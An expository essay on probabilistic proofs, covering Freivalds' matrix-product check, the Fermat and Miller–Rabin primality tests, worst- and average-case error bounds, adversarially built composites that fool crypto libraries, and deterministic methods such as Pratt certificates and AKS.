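# Probabilistic and interactive proofs: between deduction and induction

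## What makes a proof probabilistic

A probabilistic proof is a procedure that makes random choices and then accepts or rejects a mathematical claim, with a proven bound on how often it accepts a false one. Computer scientists have built such procedures since the 1970s, including the Miller–Rabin test, which software uses to decide whether a large number is prime. Interactive proofs are another kind, in which a checker asks a more powerful party random questions. The checker usually does far less work than a full verification would take, but it risks an error whose probability it can bound in advance and make as small as it likes. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who has run such a check knows that the claim is true or merely has good evidence for it.

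### Deduction and induction

A deductive proof is a sequence of steps in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Inductive evidence supports a claim by showing that it has held in every case checked so far. Such evidence carries no guarantee, and usually nobody can quantify how likely it is to mislead. Mathematicians often use it to decide what to try to prove, but they also have good reason to distrust it. The standard example of how it can mislead concerns the counting of primes.

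Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. Carl Friedrich Gauss proposed estimating it by the logarithmic integral li(x), the area under the curve 1/log t from 0 to x. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion, and according to the table in Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races*, the estimate is too high by just 3,103, or about seven parts in a million. It also seems always to be too high. *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x)* (Revers, 2025) recounts that Gauss checked this up to 3,000,000, and later computations have confirmed that π(x) is less than li(x) up to 10^19. For a long time mathematicians conjectured that the inequality always holds.

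The inequality π(x) < li(x) does fail, because in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the difference between π(x) and li(x) changes sign infinitely often. His proof gave no way to find a place where this happens. The lowest known crossover is near 1.39 × 10^316, and Revers notes that nobody knows whether it is the first.

The trouble was that all the confirming cases came from the low end of the number line, and nobody had an argument that an exception, if there was one, would show up there. Few sciences will ever have 10^19 confirming observations of anything, but without such an argument, more confirmations of the same kind help very little. Even someone who had checked every number up to 10^300 might have found no exception.

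### Freivalds' test

Now take a claim for which such an argument does exist. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two n × n matrices A and B by the schoolbook method, one combines each row of A with each column of B, which takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose that somebody hands over three matrices and claims that AB = C. The obvious way to check is to multiply A by B and compare. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper way:

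1. Toss a fair coin n times and write the results as a column r of 0s and 1s.
2. Compute Br, then multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, reject the claim. If they agree, accept it, or toss again and repeat.

The test is fast because of the order of multiplication in step 2. A(Br) equals (AB)r, so the comparison tests the product AB although the checker never computes it. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only n² multiplications, and the test does this three times. For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook product.

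A small case shows how an error can slip through. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the claimed C has rows (20, 21) and (43, 50), so that one entry in the top row is too large by 1 and its neighbour is too small by 1. There are four possible draws:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
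| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (20, 43) | reject |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (21, 50) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | accept |

The draw (0, 0) cannot detect an error in any C. The draw (1, 1) adds the two columns together, and the errors cancel. So this false C passes the check for exactly half of the draws.

A false C passes a single round with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Chen (2026) gives a short proof in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*. Let D = AB − C. If the claim is false, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The claim passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th. Suppose that every coin except the j-th has already landed. The i-th entry of Dr is then some fixed number s if the last coin gives 0, and s + d if it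 gives 1. Since d is not zero, at most one of these values can be zero, so the i-th entry is nonzero with probability at least 1/2. This holds however the other coins landed, which proves the bound.

That is the worst case. If C had rows (20, 22) and (43, 51), with an independent error in each row, only (0, 0) would miss the errors. But the kind of error is not known in advance, so the checker has to plan for the worst case.

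For exact arithmetic on real numbers, whether a check without randomness can be as fast as Freivalds' test depends on how fast matrices can be multiplied. Chen proved that a check which is right on every input needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n^ω, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power of n that any multiplication method can approach. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem states that ω is exactly 9/4; Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the argument for non-specialists. If ω has that value, a check without randomness takes at least on the order of n^2.25 steps, while Freivalds' test takes on the order of n². Many researchers expected ω to be 2, in which case randomness would save almost no time on very large matrices. Whether randomness is needed for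 this speed is still an open question for matrices over a fixed finite number system.

### Prover, verifier and repetition

The matrix C may come from an untrusted supplier, such as the owner of a rented computer who wants to avoid the work of computing it. The prover is the party that tries to get a claim accepted. It may be dishonest, and it usually has more computing power than the verifier, which makes the random choices and then accepts or rejects the claim. In Freivalds' test, the verifier computes alone and asks the supplier of C nothing. A probabilistic proof like this, in which no prover takes part, is a randomized test. Freivalds' test is still useful when the supplier is untrusted, and *Maverick* (2026), a scheme for running a language model on someone else's hardware and verifying the results, relies on it.

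Completeness and soundness error describe how good a check is. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Freivalds' test has the strongest form of completeness, since it accepts a correct product whatever its random draw. The soundness error is the highest probability, over the verifier's random choices, that the verifier accepts a false claim. For one round of Freivalds' test it is 1/2.

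Because of the word "highest", the bound covers every false claim, including one that a malicious prover has carefully prepared. Goldreich (1994), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, includes the same requirement in the definition of an interactive proof. The verifier must reject a false claim with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the prover follows. These guarantees assume that the prover cannot predict the draw. A prover who knew that the verifier would use (1, 1) could send the faulty C from the table above and be certain of success.

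An error of 1/2 is too high on its own, but the verifier can reduce it by repeating the test. If the verifier tosses fresh coins each time and rejects after any failure, a false product passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, which is below one in a million after twenty rounds. A true product passes all twenty. For n = 1,000, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, still far fewer than a billion. The verifier can also reduce the error of a single round by drawing the entries of r from a larger range than 0 and 1. When the arithmetic takes place in a finite field (a finite number system in which one can divide by anything except zero), *Maverick* gives the error of one round as at most one divided by the size of the field. With a billion elements in the field, one round is enough for most purposes.

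The same reasoning applies to any check that samples. Suppose that a fault affects a fraction d of the places where a checker might look. One random look misses it with probability 1 − d, and k independent looks all miss it with probability

(1 − d)^k.

If the fault affects one place in a hundred, 100 looks still miss it more than a third of the time, and it takes 459 looks to bring the chance of a miss below 1%. More generally, if the fault affects a small fraction d of the places, it takes about 4.6/d looks to bring the chance of a miss down to 1%.

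This formula shows why spot checks often work poorly and Freivalds' test works well. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 product C contains one wrong entry. If the verifier recomputes randomly chosen entries of C, d is one in a million, and each check takes 1,000 multiplications. One round of Freivalds' test takes three million multiplications, enough for 3,000 spot checks, which would all miss the error with probability 99.7%. In Freivalds' test, the verifier picks a random vector r instead, and at least half of the possible vectors reveal the same error. Much of the ingenuity in this field goes into making even the smallest fault show up in a large fraction of the places where the verifier might look.

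### Four classes of problems

To compare what different verifiers can check, computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. They count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Four classes of yes-or-no problems come up repeatedly:

- P: problems that an algorithm without randomness can solve in polynomial time.
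- NP: problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that such an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as a colouring of a map certifies that three colours suffice for it.
- BPP: problems that an algorithm with coins can solve in polynomial time, with a probability of error of at most 1/3 on every input.
- PSPACE: problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

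The error bound of 1/3 is a convention, because repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote makes the error as small as one likes. P lies inside each of the other classes, and both NP and BPP lie inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP, but *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November 2026. Checking whether AB = C is in P, because one can multiply A by B and compare the result with C. The coin flips in Freivalds' test therefore save time on a problem that was already feasible.

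### A theorem and a draw

Any check of this kind combines a theorem with a random draw, and much of the philosophical dispute comes from looking at only one of them. The theorem is that, for any inputs where AB differs from C, at most half of the possible vectors r let the claim pass. It has an ordinary deductive proof. The draw is an event in the world, in which a particular machine produced a particular r on a particular day and the two sides agreed. No theorem guarantees that the coins were fair or the tosses independent.

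If A(Br) and Cr differ, then AB is certainly not C, and anyone can confirm this by redoing the arithmetic with the same r. Probability matters only when the verifier accepts. Without the theorem, a passed round would be just one more confirming instance, like another x at which π(x) turns out to be below li(x). The theorem guarantees that a false claim would probably have failed the checks performed, a guarantee Gauss didn't have. This is the argument for treating probabilistic proofs as a middle ground between deduction and induction.

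One way to resist that description is to say that the procedure is really induction. A verifier who accepts C after twenty rounds has checked twenty of the 2^n vectors and drawn a conclusion about all of them, much as an inspector passes a shipment after opening a few crates. Goldreich writes that the verifier may "toss coins and rule by statistical evidence", which fits this reading, but he also stresses in the same passage that the probability of error has an explicit bound.

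The other is to say that it is deduction with a more modest conclusion. The verifier has derived that either AB = C or an event with a probability of at most one in a million has just occurred. Goldreich's lecture slides, also called *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, contain a fable that fits this reading. Athena claims that nectar from the new silver-coated jars tastes less sweet than nectar from the old gold-decorated ones. Zeus has a hundred glasses poured, each from a jar chosen at random, and Athena names the source of every one. "My child, you are either right or extremely lucky," Zeus replies. The gods know that luck is not among Athena's attributes, so they conclude that she is right.

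If the pouring really was random, Zeus can deduce that Athena is "right or extremely lucky". Ruling out luck is a further step, which the gods take because of something they know about Athena. So the deductive reading seems correct about the error bound but incomplete about the claim itself, which is what the verifier wanted to know. The inductive reading accounts for the further step but gives little weight to the theorem that separates this sample from Gauss's.

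The one-in-a-million bound applies to the chance that a false C would pass all twenty rounds, not to the chance that a C that has passed is false. To calculate the second chance, the verifier also needs an estimate of how often such claims are false before testing. Mathematicians can supply one for large numbers that might be prime.

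## Testing whether a large number is prime and reading the result

A whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it, and composite otherwise. People need large primes mainly for cryptography. An RSA key, which a bank's website may use to sign its messages, depends on two secret primes of at least 1,024 bits each, or about 308 decimal digits. Software finds them by drawing random odd numbers of the right length until one passes a test. Dividing such a number by every prime up to its square root would take more than 10^150 divisions. Tests without randomness can be far faster, but most software uses a randomized test that is faster still.

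### The Fermat test

The simplest fast test uses a theorem of Pierre de Fermat. The notation x mod n means the remainder when x is divided by n. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) mod p is 1. To test a number n, the verifier picks a base a and computes a^(n−1) mod n. Any result other than 1 proves that n is composite. For n = 15 and a = 2, the power is 2^14 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 is composite without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

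The verifier can handle a 300-digit exponent by repeated squaring. To compute 2^35, it squares 2 five times to get 2^2, 2^4, 2^8, 2^16 and 2^32, then multiplies 2^32, 2^2 and 2 together. Taking the remainder after every step keeps the numbers short. A 1,024-bit exponent takes about a thousand squarings and at most about a thousand other multiplications.

The Fermat test fails to expose some composites, which pass it for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. If 3 does not divide a, then a^2 mod 3 is 1, so a^560 mod 3 is also 1. The same reasoning applies to 11 and 17, using a^10 and a^16. So a^560 mod 561 is 1 whenever a shares no factor with 561, which is true of 320 of the 560 bases from 1 to 560.

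A Carmichael number is a composite that passes the Fermat test for every base with which it shares no prime factor. The smallest is 561, and the 240 bases below it that do share a factor with it still reveal that it is composite. But a large Carmichael number may have only large prime factors. Finding a base that reveals it as composite is then about as unlikely as guessing one of its factors, and repeating the test hardly helps. The Fermat test therefore has no useful bound on its soundness error.

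### The Miller–Rabin test

The Miller–Rabin test fixes this by using another property of primes. If p is prime and x² mod p is 1, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so p divides x − 1 or x + 1. Therefore x mod p is either 1 or p − 1, which can be written as −1 because the two are equivalent modulo p. A composite number can have other square roots of 1. For example, 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561.

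Gary Miller's version of 1976 used no randomness but assumed an extension of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rabin replaced the assumption with random bases. The test of an odd number n goes as follows:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd, so that n − 1 = 2^s × m with m odd.
2. Draw a random base b between 2 and n − 2.
3. Compute b^m mod n. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round.
4. Otherwise square the result up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. If n − 1 appears, n passes the round.
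5. If n − 1 never appears, reject n as composite.
6. After a pass, repeat from step 2 with a fresh base. Accept n as probably prime once it has passed k rounds.

A prime n always passes the test. By Fermat's theorem, continuing the squaring to b^(n−1) would give 1 modulo n. The value just before the first 1 is a square root of 1. Since it is not 1 itself, it must be −1 when n is prime.

To test 561, we first write 560 as 2^4 × 35. With base 2, the test computes 2^35 mod 561 = 263, and repeated squaring then gives 166, 67 and 1. The number before 1 is 67 rather than 560, so 561 is composite. In this case the calculation also yields factors. Since 561 divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 but divides neither 66 nor 68, it shares a factor with each. These factors are 33 and 17, and 561 = 33 × 17.

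A single round of the test can pass a composite number. For example, 221 = 13 × 17, and 220 = 2^2 × 55. With base 174, the test computes 174^55 mod 221 = 47, then 47^2 mod 221 = 220, so 221 passes. A base for which a composite passes, such as 174, is called a liar. With base 137, the results are 188 and then 205. Neither is 220, so 137 is a witness, a base that shows the number is composite.

### Why at most a quarter of the bases lie

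*Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) proved that for every composite n above 4, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses. Louis Monier found an exact formula for the number of liars, the bases that are not witnesses. *Four primality testing algorithms* (Schoof, 2008) gives a shorter proof, which starts from the fact that the remainders of a random base b modulo the different prime factors of n behave like independent draws.

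If b is a liar, then either b^m is 1, or −1 appears at some step, the same one modulo every prime factor of n. Schoof uses this to derive an exponent E, depending only on n, such that for every liar b, b^E is either 1 modulo all the prime factors or −1 modulo all of them. For n = 221, E is 110. Base 174 gives −1 modulo both 13 and 17, while base 137 gives 10 modulo 13 and 1 modulo 17.

Modulo any one prime factor, at most half of the possible remainders give 1 at this exponent, and at most half give −1. If n has t different prime factors, the share of liars is therefore at most

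2 × (1/2)^t.

This is at most 1/4 when t is at least 3. When n has only two prime factors it is 1/2, and the proof needs another step. For each factor, the share of remainders that give 1 is 1/2 divided by a whole number, so it is either 1/2 or at most 1/4. Schoof shows that it can be 1/2 for both factors only if the factors are equal. Since they are different, the share of liars is at most 2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4. Powers of a single prime, such as 25, need a short separate argument.

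Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen had published a different randomized test in 1977. It compares b^((n−1)/2) mod n with the Jacobi symbol, which is quick to compute even without knowing the factors of n. The two always agree when n is prime, but when n is composite they agree for at most half of the bases. The encyclopedia article *Miller–Rabin primality test* gives the resulting error bound after k rounds as 2^−k, compared with 4^−k for Miller–Rabin. For n = 561 and base 2, both 2^280 mod 561 and the Jacobi symbol are 1, so the Solovay–Strassen test accepts 561, while Miller–Rabin rejects it with the same base.

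### "Composite" is certain and "prime" is not

As with Freivalds' test, only a rejection is certain. A witness proves deductively that n is composite, but an acceptance comes with no such proof that n is prime, which is why Schoof says that Miller–Rabin is strictly speaking a "compositeness test".

Rabin and Vaughan Pratt used the test to identify 2^400 − 593 as the largest prime below 2^400. They had proofs that every number between the two is composite, but their evidence that 2^400 − 593 is itself prime was that it had passed repeated rounds of the test.

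### The chance that an accepted number is composite

Like the bound for Freivalds' test, 4^−k limits the chance that a composite number passes k rounds, not the chance that a number that has passed is composite. The University of Washington teaching slide *Evaluating Randomized Primality Testing* confuses the two when it gives 1 in 2^100 as the probability that a number that has passed 50 times is not prime.

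Rabin rejected that reading in the 1980 paper, calling it "nonsensical since n is either prime or not". Rabin claimed instead that 2^100 applications of the test, with 50 bases each, should produce one wrong answer on average. But this count includes applications that correctly return "composite", so it doesn't limit the share of acceptances that are wrong. If someone tests only composites, acceptances will be extremely rare, and all of them will be wrong.

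Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, point out that the missing figure is the proportion of primes among the numbers that might have been tested. If n was drawn at random, the way it was drawn determines this proportion, and it makes sense to ask how often such an n is composite, even though any particular n is either prime or not.

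Valiant (2019) shows that the number of primes up to x lies between x/(ln x + 2) and x/(ln x − 4), where ln is the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 2^1024 is about 710, so roughly 1 in 710 numbers near 2^1024 is prime. Primes of this size are all odd, so about 1 in 355 odd numbers is prime. Before testing, the odds are therefore about 354 to 1 that a random odd number near 2^1024 is composite.

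Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the chance that a composite passes, divided by the chance that a prime passes. A prime passes with certainty, so after k rounds the odds of compositeness are at most

354 × 4^−k.

| Rounds | Chance that a composite passes, at most | Odds that an accepted number is composite, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 88 to 1 |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 0.35 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 3.4 × 10^−4 to 1 |
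| 40 | 8.3 × 10^−25 | 3 × 10^−22 to 1 |

After one round, the bound is too weak to show that a number that passes is probably prime. Suppose we draw 355,000 odd numbers of this size. About 1,000 are prime, and all of them pass. If a quarter of the composites also passed, 88,500 composites would be accepted, making up nearly 99% of all accepted numbers. At the same rate, we would expect less than one composite among the thousand primes after ten rounds. After forty rounds, the initial odds that a number is prime hardly matter.

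They matter a great deal if nobody knows where the number came from. Beauchemin and colleagues write that the verifier is then "at a complete loss" for a probability. The verifier can only say, as Zeus does in his reply to Athena, that either the number is prime or an event with a probability of at most 4^−k has occurred.

### Random composites rarely have many liars

Hardly any composites have as many liars as the theorem allows, though the table assumes that they all do. Only four of the 218 bases between 2 and 219 are liars for 221, and only eight of 558 are liars for 561. Beauchemin and colleagues mention that 15,015 = 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 has no liars except the trivial bases 1 and 15,014. In Rabin's runs, the first or second base always exposed a composite.

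This is why Donald Knuth turns out to be right that if one certified a billion primes with 25 rounds each, the expected number of mistakes would be less than one millionth. The obvious argument for his estimate multiplies a billion by 4^−25, which makes the error just described. If a quarter of the bases were liars for every composite, and the candidates were random 1,024-bit odd numbers, the expected number of mistakes would be 354 times that product, or about 0.0003. Beauchemin and colleagues used the average number of liars to prove Knuth's claim for sufficiently large numbers.

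They also gave a reason to expect that average to be low. With base 2, 561 passes the Fermat test but fails Miller–Rabin, and the failure reveals a factor. Every base that behaves this way reveals a factor, and an odd composite that isn't a power of a single prime has at least as many of these bases as it has liars. If a quarter of the bases were liars for every composite, at least another quarter would reveal a factor. A few random bases would then be enough to factor the public part of an RSA key, which no published method comes close to doing for keys of normal size.

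Raising the low average error of one round to the kth power does not give the average error of k rounds, because the rounds on a random number are not independent. A composite that has passed once is more likely than other composites to have many liars, and so more likely to pass again. Beauchemin and colleagues therefore used the average error for the first round only, and the worst-case error of one quarter for every later round.

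Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, found much sharper bounds. They considered a procedure that draws random odd numbers of b bits, gives each of them k rounds and returns the first to pass them all. For k between 3 and b/9, and b at least 21, the probability that it returns a composite is below

b^(3/2) × 2^k × k^(−1/2) × 4^(2 − √(kb)).

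With b = 1,024 and k = 4, the factors are 2^15, 2^4, 2^−1 and 2^−124, and their product is 2^−106, or about 10^−32. The worst-case calculation for the same four rounds gives odds of 1.4 to 1 that the accepted number is composite.

Damgård and colleagues also showed that the probability is at most 4^−k for numbers of 51 bits or more, and *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* (1996) extended this to every length from 2 bits up. So the figure on the Washington slide is correct for odd numbers drawn uniformly at random, although it doesn't follow from the bound on liars and fails for numbers chosen any other way.

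### How many rounds to run

The number of rounds depends on who chose the number. For software that generates its own RSA primes, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US standard of 2023, uses the average-case bounds:

| Length of each prime | Rounds for an error of 2^−100 | Rounds for a stricter target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 4 | 5 (for 2^−112) |
| 1,536 bits | 3 | 4 (for 2^−128) |
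| 2,048 bits | 2 | 4 (for 2^−144) |

Longer numbers need fewer rounds, because composites that pass the test for many bases are rarer among them. Some methods of building RSA primes use auxiliary primes of just over 140 bits, which need at least 32 rounds for an error probability of 2^−100.

The standard warns readers not to confuse the two probabilities. Someone who generates a prime mostly cares how likely an accepted number is to be composite. For someone who validates a number that another party supplied, the chance that a composite would pass the test may matter more. That chance is 4^−k after k rounds in the worst case, so reducing it to 2^−128 takes 64 rounds, whatever the length of the number.

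OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, now follows both rules. Its general test runs at least 64 rounds, or at least 128 if the number is longer than 2,048 bits, according to the manual page *BN_generate_prime*. For generating RSA keys under the US standard, the developer slontis replaced a fixed 64 rounds with NIST's much lower counts in *Improve FIPS RSA keygen performance*. Botan, another library, uses the worst-case count unless the number is random.

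### Composites chosen to pass

Someone who wants a composite accepted can look for one with as many liars (bases for which it passes the test) as possible. Nearly a quarter of the bases are liars for 79,003 = 199 × 397, and numbers of cryptographic size can be just as bad. Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018), in *Prime and Prejudice*, built such numbers and tried them on the main cryptographic libraries.

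OpenSSL at that time took its default number of rounds from a table of average-case estimates. For numbers of 1,300 bits or more, the default was two rounds, with a documented error below 2^−80. Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composites that passed with a probability of 1/16, the maximum that the theorem about liars allows for two rounds. The mistake was to apply a guarantee about random numbers to a number that an adversary had picked. An adversary who can submit a new number after each rejection would need about sixteen attempts.

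A verifier can detect this fault by rerunning the test several times. The bases are still random, so the composite will soon fail, and a single failure proves that it is not prime.

Rerunning the test does not help if the adversary knows which bases the software will use. The theorem limits the share of liars among all bases, but every base on a short list could still be a liar. François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite for which, according to *Miller–Rabin primality test*, every base below 307 is a liar. Davenport had encountered the problem in a computer algebra system and had already reported, in *Primality Testing Revisited*, a 29-digit composite that passes for a fixed set of bases.

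Several of the libraries that Albrecht and colleagues examined drew their bases at random, but from a fixed list of small primes. The adversary can construct a composite that passes for every base on the list, so the random choice makes no difference. GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, drew from the full range but restarted its random number generator in the same state for every test, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. Albrecht and colleagues found a 1,024-bit composite that always passed GMP's test with up to 15 rounds, the minimum that GMP's documentation recommended.

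Software with this fault gives the same wrong answer on every run, so consistent results don't show that the answer is right. Finding the fault requires reading how the software picks its bases or retesting the number with bases from an independent source. Each of those bases exposes a composite with a probability of at least 3/4. A list of bases published in advance is open to the same attack.

Testing a number with a fixed list of bases is as good as a proof if the number is below a limit that somebody has searched completely. Beauchemin and colleagues note that the bases 2, 5, 7 and 13 together give the right answer for every number up to 25 billion. The bases 2, 3, 5 and 7 give one wrong answer in that range, for 3,215,031,751.

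The consequences of accepting a composite number as prime can be hard to see. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret over an open line using a large public prime. If the supposed prime is a suitable composite, the exchange still appears to work, but whoever chose the number can recover the secret from the recorded traffic. Albrecht and colleagues cite socat, a data-transfer tool popular with security professionals. Its maintainers discovered that a 1,024-bit number built into the program was not prime, and they could not rule out that somebody had planted it.

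After the 2018 findings, WolfSSL switched to pseudorandom bases and Botan increased its number of rounds. Bouncy Castle replaced its check of Diffie–Hellman numbers with a list of approved ones, but GMP and Cryptlib were unchanged when the paper appeared. In *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, Massimo and Paterson later proposed a test with a guarantee for all inputs. It takes only the number to be tested, so callers can't choose how many rounds to run. OpenSSL has offered a function of this form since version 3.0.

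Albrecht and colleagues recommend the Baillie–PSW test, which combines one Miller–Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test. The Lucas test checks a property of primes that involves sequences like the Fibonacci numbers. For example, if a prime p leaves a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 5, then p divides the (p + 1)th Fibonacci number, so 7 divides the eighth, which is 21. NIST also allows a Lucas test after the Miller–Rabin rounds for extra assurance. *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) bounds the average-case error of a version of the Lucas test with random parameters.

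Albrecht and colleagues know of no composite that passes the Baillie–PSW test, and a search has found none below 2^64. But the test uses a fixed base, and nobody has proved an error bound for it on numbers chosen by an adversary. Carl Pomerance has given a heuristic argument that infinitely many composites pass. The case for using the test on larger numbers is inductive, like the case for Gauss's inequality before Littlewood disproved it, but it has more support because people have tried hard to construct a counterexample and failed.

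### Faulty randomness and faulty hardware

Computers usually get their random bases from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence. If the seed is poor, the bases may be predictable or may repeat, and sixty rounds with the same base provide no more evidence than one. If the software also draws the candidates from that generator, they may not be uniformly distributed, in which case the average-case bounds behind NIST's low round counts do not apply. OpenSSL refuses to generate a prime if it cannot seed its generator.

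A verifier can find repeated bases in a log of the draws but may miss a predictable sequence, because it can look random to anyone who lacks the secret behind it. NIST once standardized Dual EC, a generator whose output an adversary could predict if they had chosen one of its constants. Albrecht and colleagues recount that Juniper's use of it in network equipment allowed an adversary to decrypt private connections. A verifier who doesn't trust a generator can combine its output with bits from an unrelated source.

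Machine faults can also cause errors. Rabin calculated that 30 rounds would give one expected error "in a billion billion tests", and remarked that this seemed small next to the frequency of machine errors. With 64 rounds, the bound on the error probability is about 3 × 10^−39. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault makes a computer accept a composite once in 10^15 runs. The total risk is then about 10^−15 whether the test uses 30 rounds or 300.

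Most faults probably do more damage to the verdict "composite", even though it is the one that is certain in theory. If a bit flips in the middle of a round, the result is usually an arbitrary remainder, which will almost never be 1 or n − 1. A prime will then fail the round, while a composite will fail much as it would have anyway. Rabin therefore qualifies his guarantee that "composite" is always correct with the phrase "barring computational error". Such errors are easy to check for, because a second computer can repeat the calculation with the same base.

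A fault would normally have to affect the final comparison or the code around it for the test to accept a composite. A fault could also change the stored number after the test, so that the number in use is not the one that passed. With an RSA key, the problem soon becomes apparent because, as NIST points out, signatures made with a composite in place of a prime will almost certainly fail to verify.

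Primality tests that don't use randomness run on the same machines as those that do. Jackson (2017) observes in *What is a Theorem?* that material defects or tampering could corrupt their results too, and that mathematicians trust those results because experience has shown computers to be very reliable. Once a randomized test's stated error probability is far below any plausible rate of hardware faults, a verifier who wants more assurance should run a different program on a different machine.

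## Deciding whether the randomness can be removed

A verifier can also establish that a number is prime without relying on random bases. The main methods are a certificate (a short list of numbers that makes primality easy to confirm), the AKS test of 2002, and Miller's test of 1976. All three yield a deductive proof, but they require very different amounts of computation, and Miller's test depended on an unproved hypothesis until November 2026.

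### Certificates

In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. For 103, it consists of the base 5 and the factorization 102 = 2 × 3 × 17. The verifier computes 5^102 mod 103 and gets 1. It then divides the exponent by each prime factor and finds that 5^51, 5^34 and 5^6 leave remainders of 102, 56 and 72. If any power of 5 before the 102nd had been 1, at least one of these would have been 1 too. So the first 102 powers of 5 are all different modulo 103 and include every number from 1 to 102. None of them shares a factor with 103, so 103 is prime.

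The certificate must also show that the factors 2, 3 and 17 are prime, and large factors need their own certificates. The full certificate stays short because the odd primes needed to certify a prime p have a product of at most (p − 1)/2. For a 1,024-bit prime, it therefore contains at most 1,024 odd primes, and a computer can check it quickly. This proved that primality is in NP. Finding the certificate is much harder because it requires factoring p − 1, which for a number of this size can take far more computing than any of the tests.

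In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Joe Kilian avoided this problem by using elliptic curves. An elliptic curve modulo p is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, together with a rule for adding two solutions. Repeatedly adding a solution to itself replaces the powers of 5 used for 103. Whereas p − 1 is fixed, the number of solutions depends on a and b, so the software can pick another curve at random if that number is hard to factor. According to PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality*, a 1992 modification by Adleman and Huang always produces a certificate in randomized polynomial time.

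This method uses randomness only to search for a certificate. Anyone can check the finished certificate without randomness, so a rigged random number generator might slow the search but could not get a composite number accepted as prime.

### The AKS test

Sun (2009), in *Primes is in P*, lists what was wrong with the earlier tests: they were randomized, relied on unproved conjectures, or took slightly more than polynomial time. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, gave a test with none of these defects, which they had first announced in 2002. It starts from an identity between polynomials. If a shares no factor with n, then n is prime exactly when

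(x − a)^n = x^n − a (mod n),

where one compares the coefficients on the two sides modulo n. For n = 5 and a = 1, the left side is x^5 − 5x^4 + 10x^3 − 10x^2 + 5x − 1, and 5 divides every coefficient in the middle. For n = 4 it is x^4 − 4x^3 + 6x^2 − 4x + 1. Since 4 does not divide 6, the identity fails.

Nobody could write out the left side for a 1,024-bit n, because it has n + 1 coefficients. The AKS test shortens both sides by treating x^r as 1 for some small r, so that x^(r+2) becomes x^2 and only r coefficients remain. A composite might pass this shortened comparison for one value of a, so the computer tries many. In the version in *Primality Testing in Polynomial Time*, the computer first rejects n if it is a power of a smaller number. It then looks for a prime r such that r − 1 has a large prime factor, rejecting n if it shares a factor with a candidate r along the way. Finally, it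 compares the two shortened sides for every a from 1 to 2√r log n. The theorem behind the test is that only a prime can pass all of these steps, and that a suitable r always turns up early enough to keep the running time polynomial.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that the time grows roughly as (log n)^10.5, and Lenstra and Pomerance (2016), in *Primality testing with Gaussian periods*, reduced the exponent to 6. Doubling the length of the number then multiplies the time by about 64, compared with 8 for one Miller–Rabin round with schoolbook multiplication. Ignoring constant factors, a 1,024-bit number takes about 10^18 steps with the improved AKS test and 10^9 with one Miller–Rabin round. AKS settled that primality is in P, but it is a poor way to find primes for an RSA key.

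### Miller's test and the Riemann hypothesis

Miller's test uses the same calculation as Miller–Rabin, but it tries every base up to a limit. Bach (1990) showed in *Explicit bounds for primality testing and related problems* that a limit of 2 ln² n is enough if the Extended Riemann Hypothesis holds, because every composite n then has a witness no larger than that.

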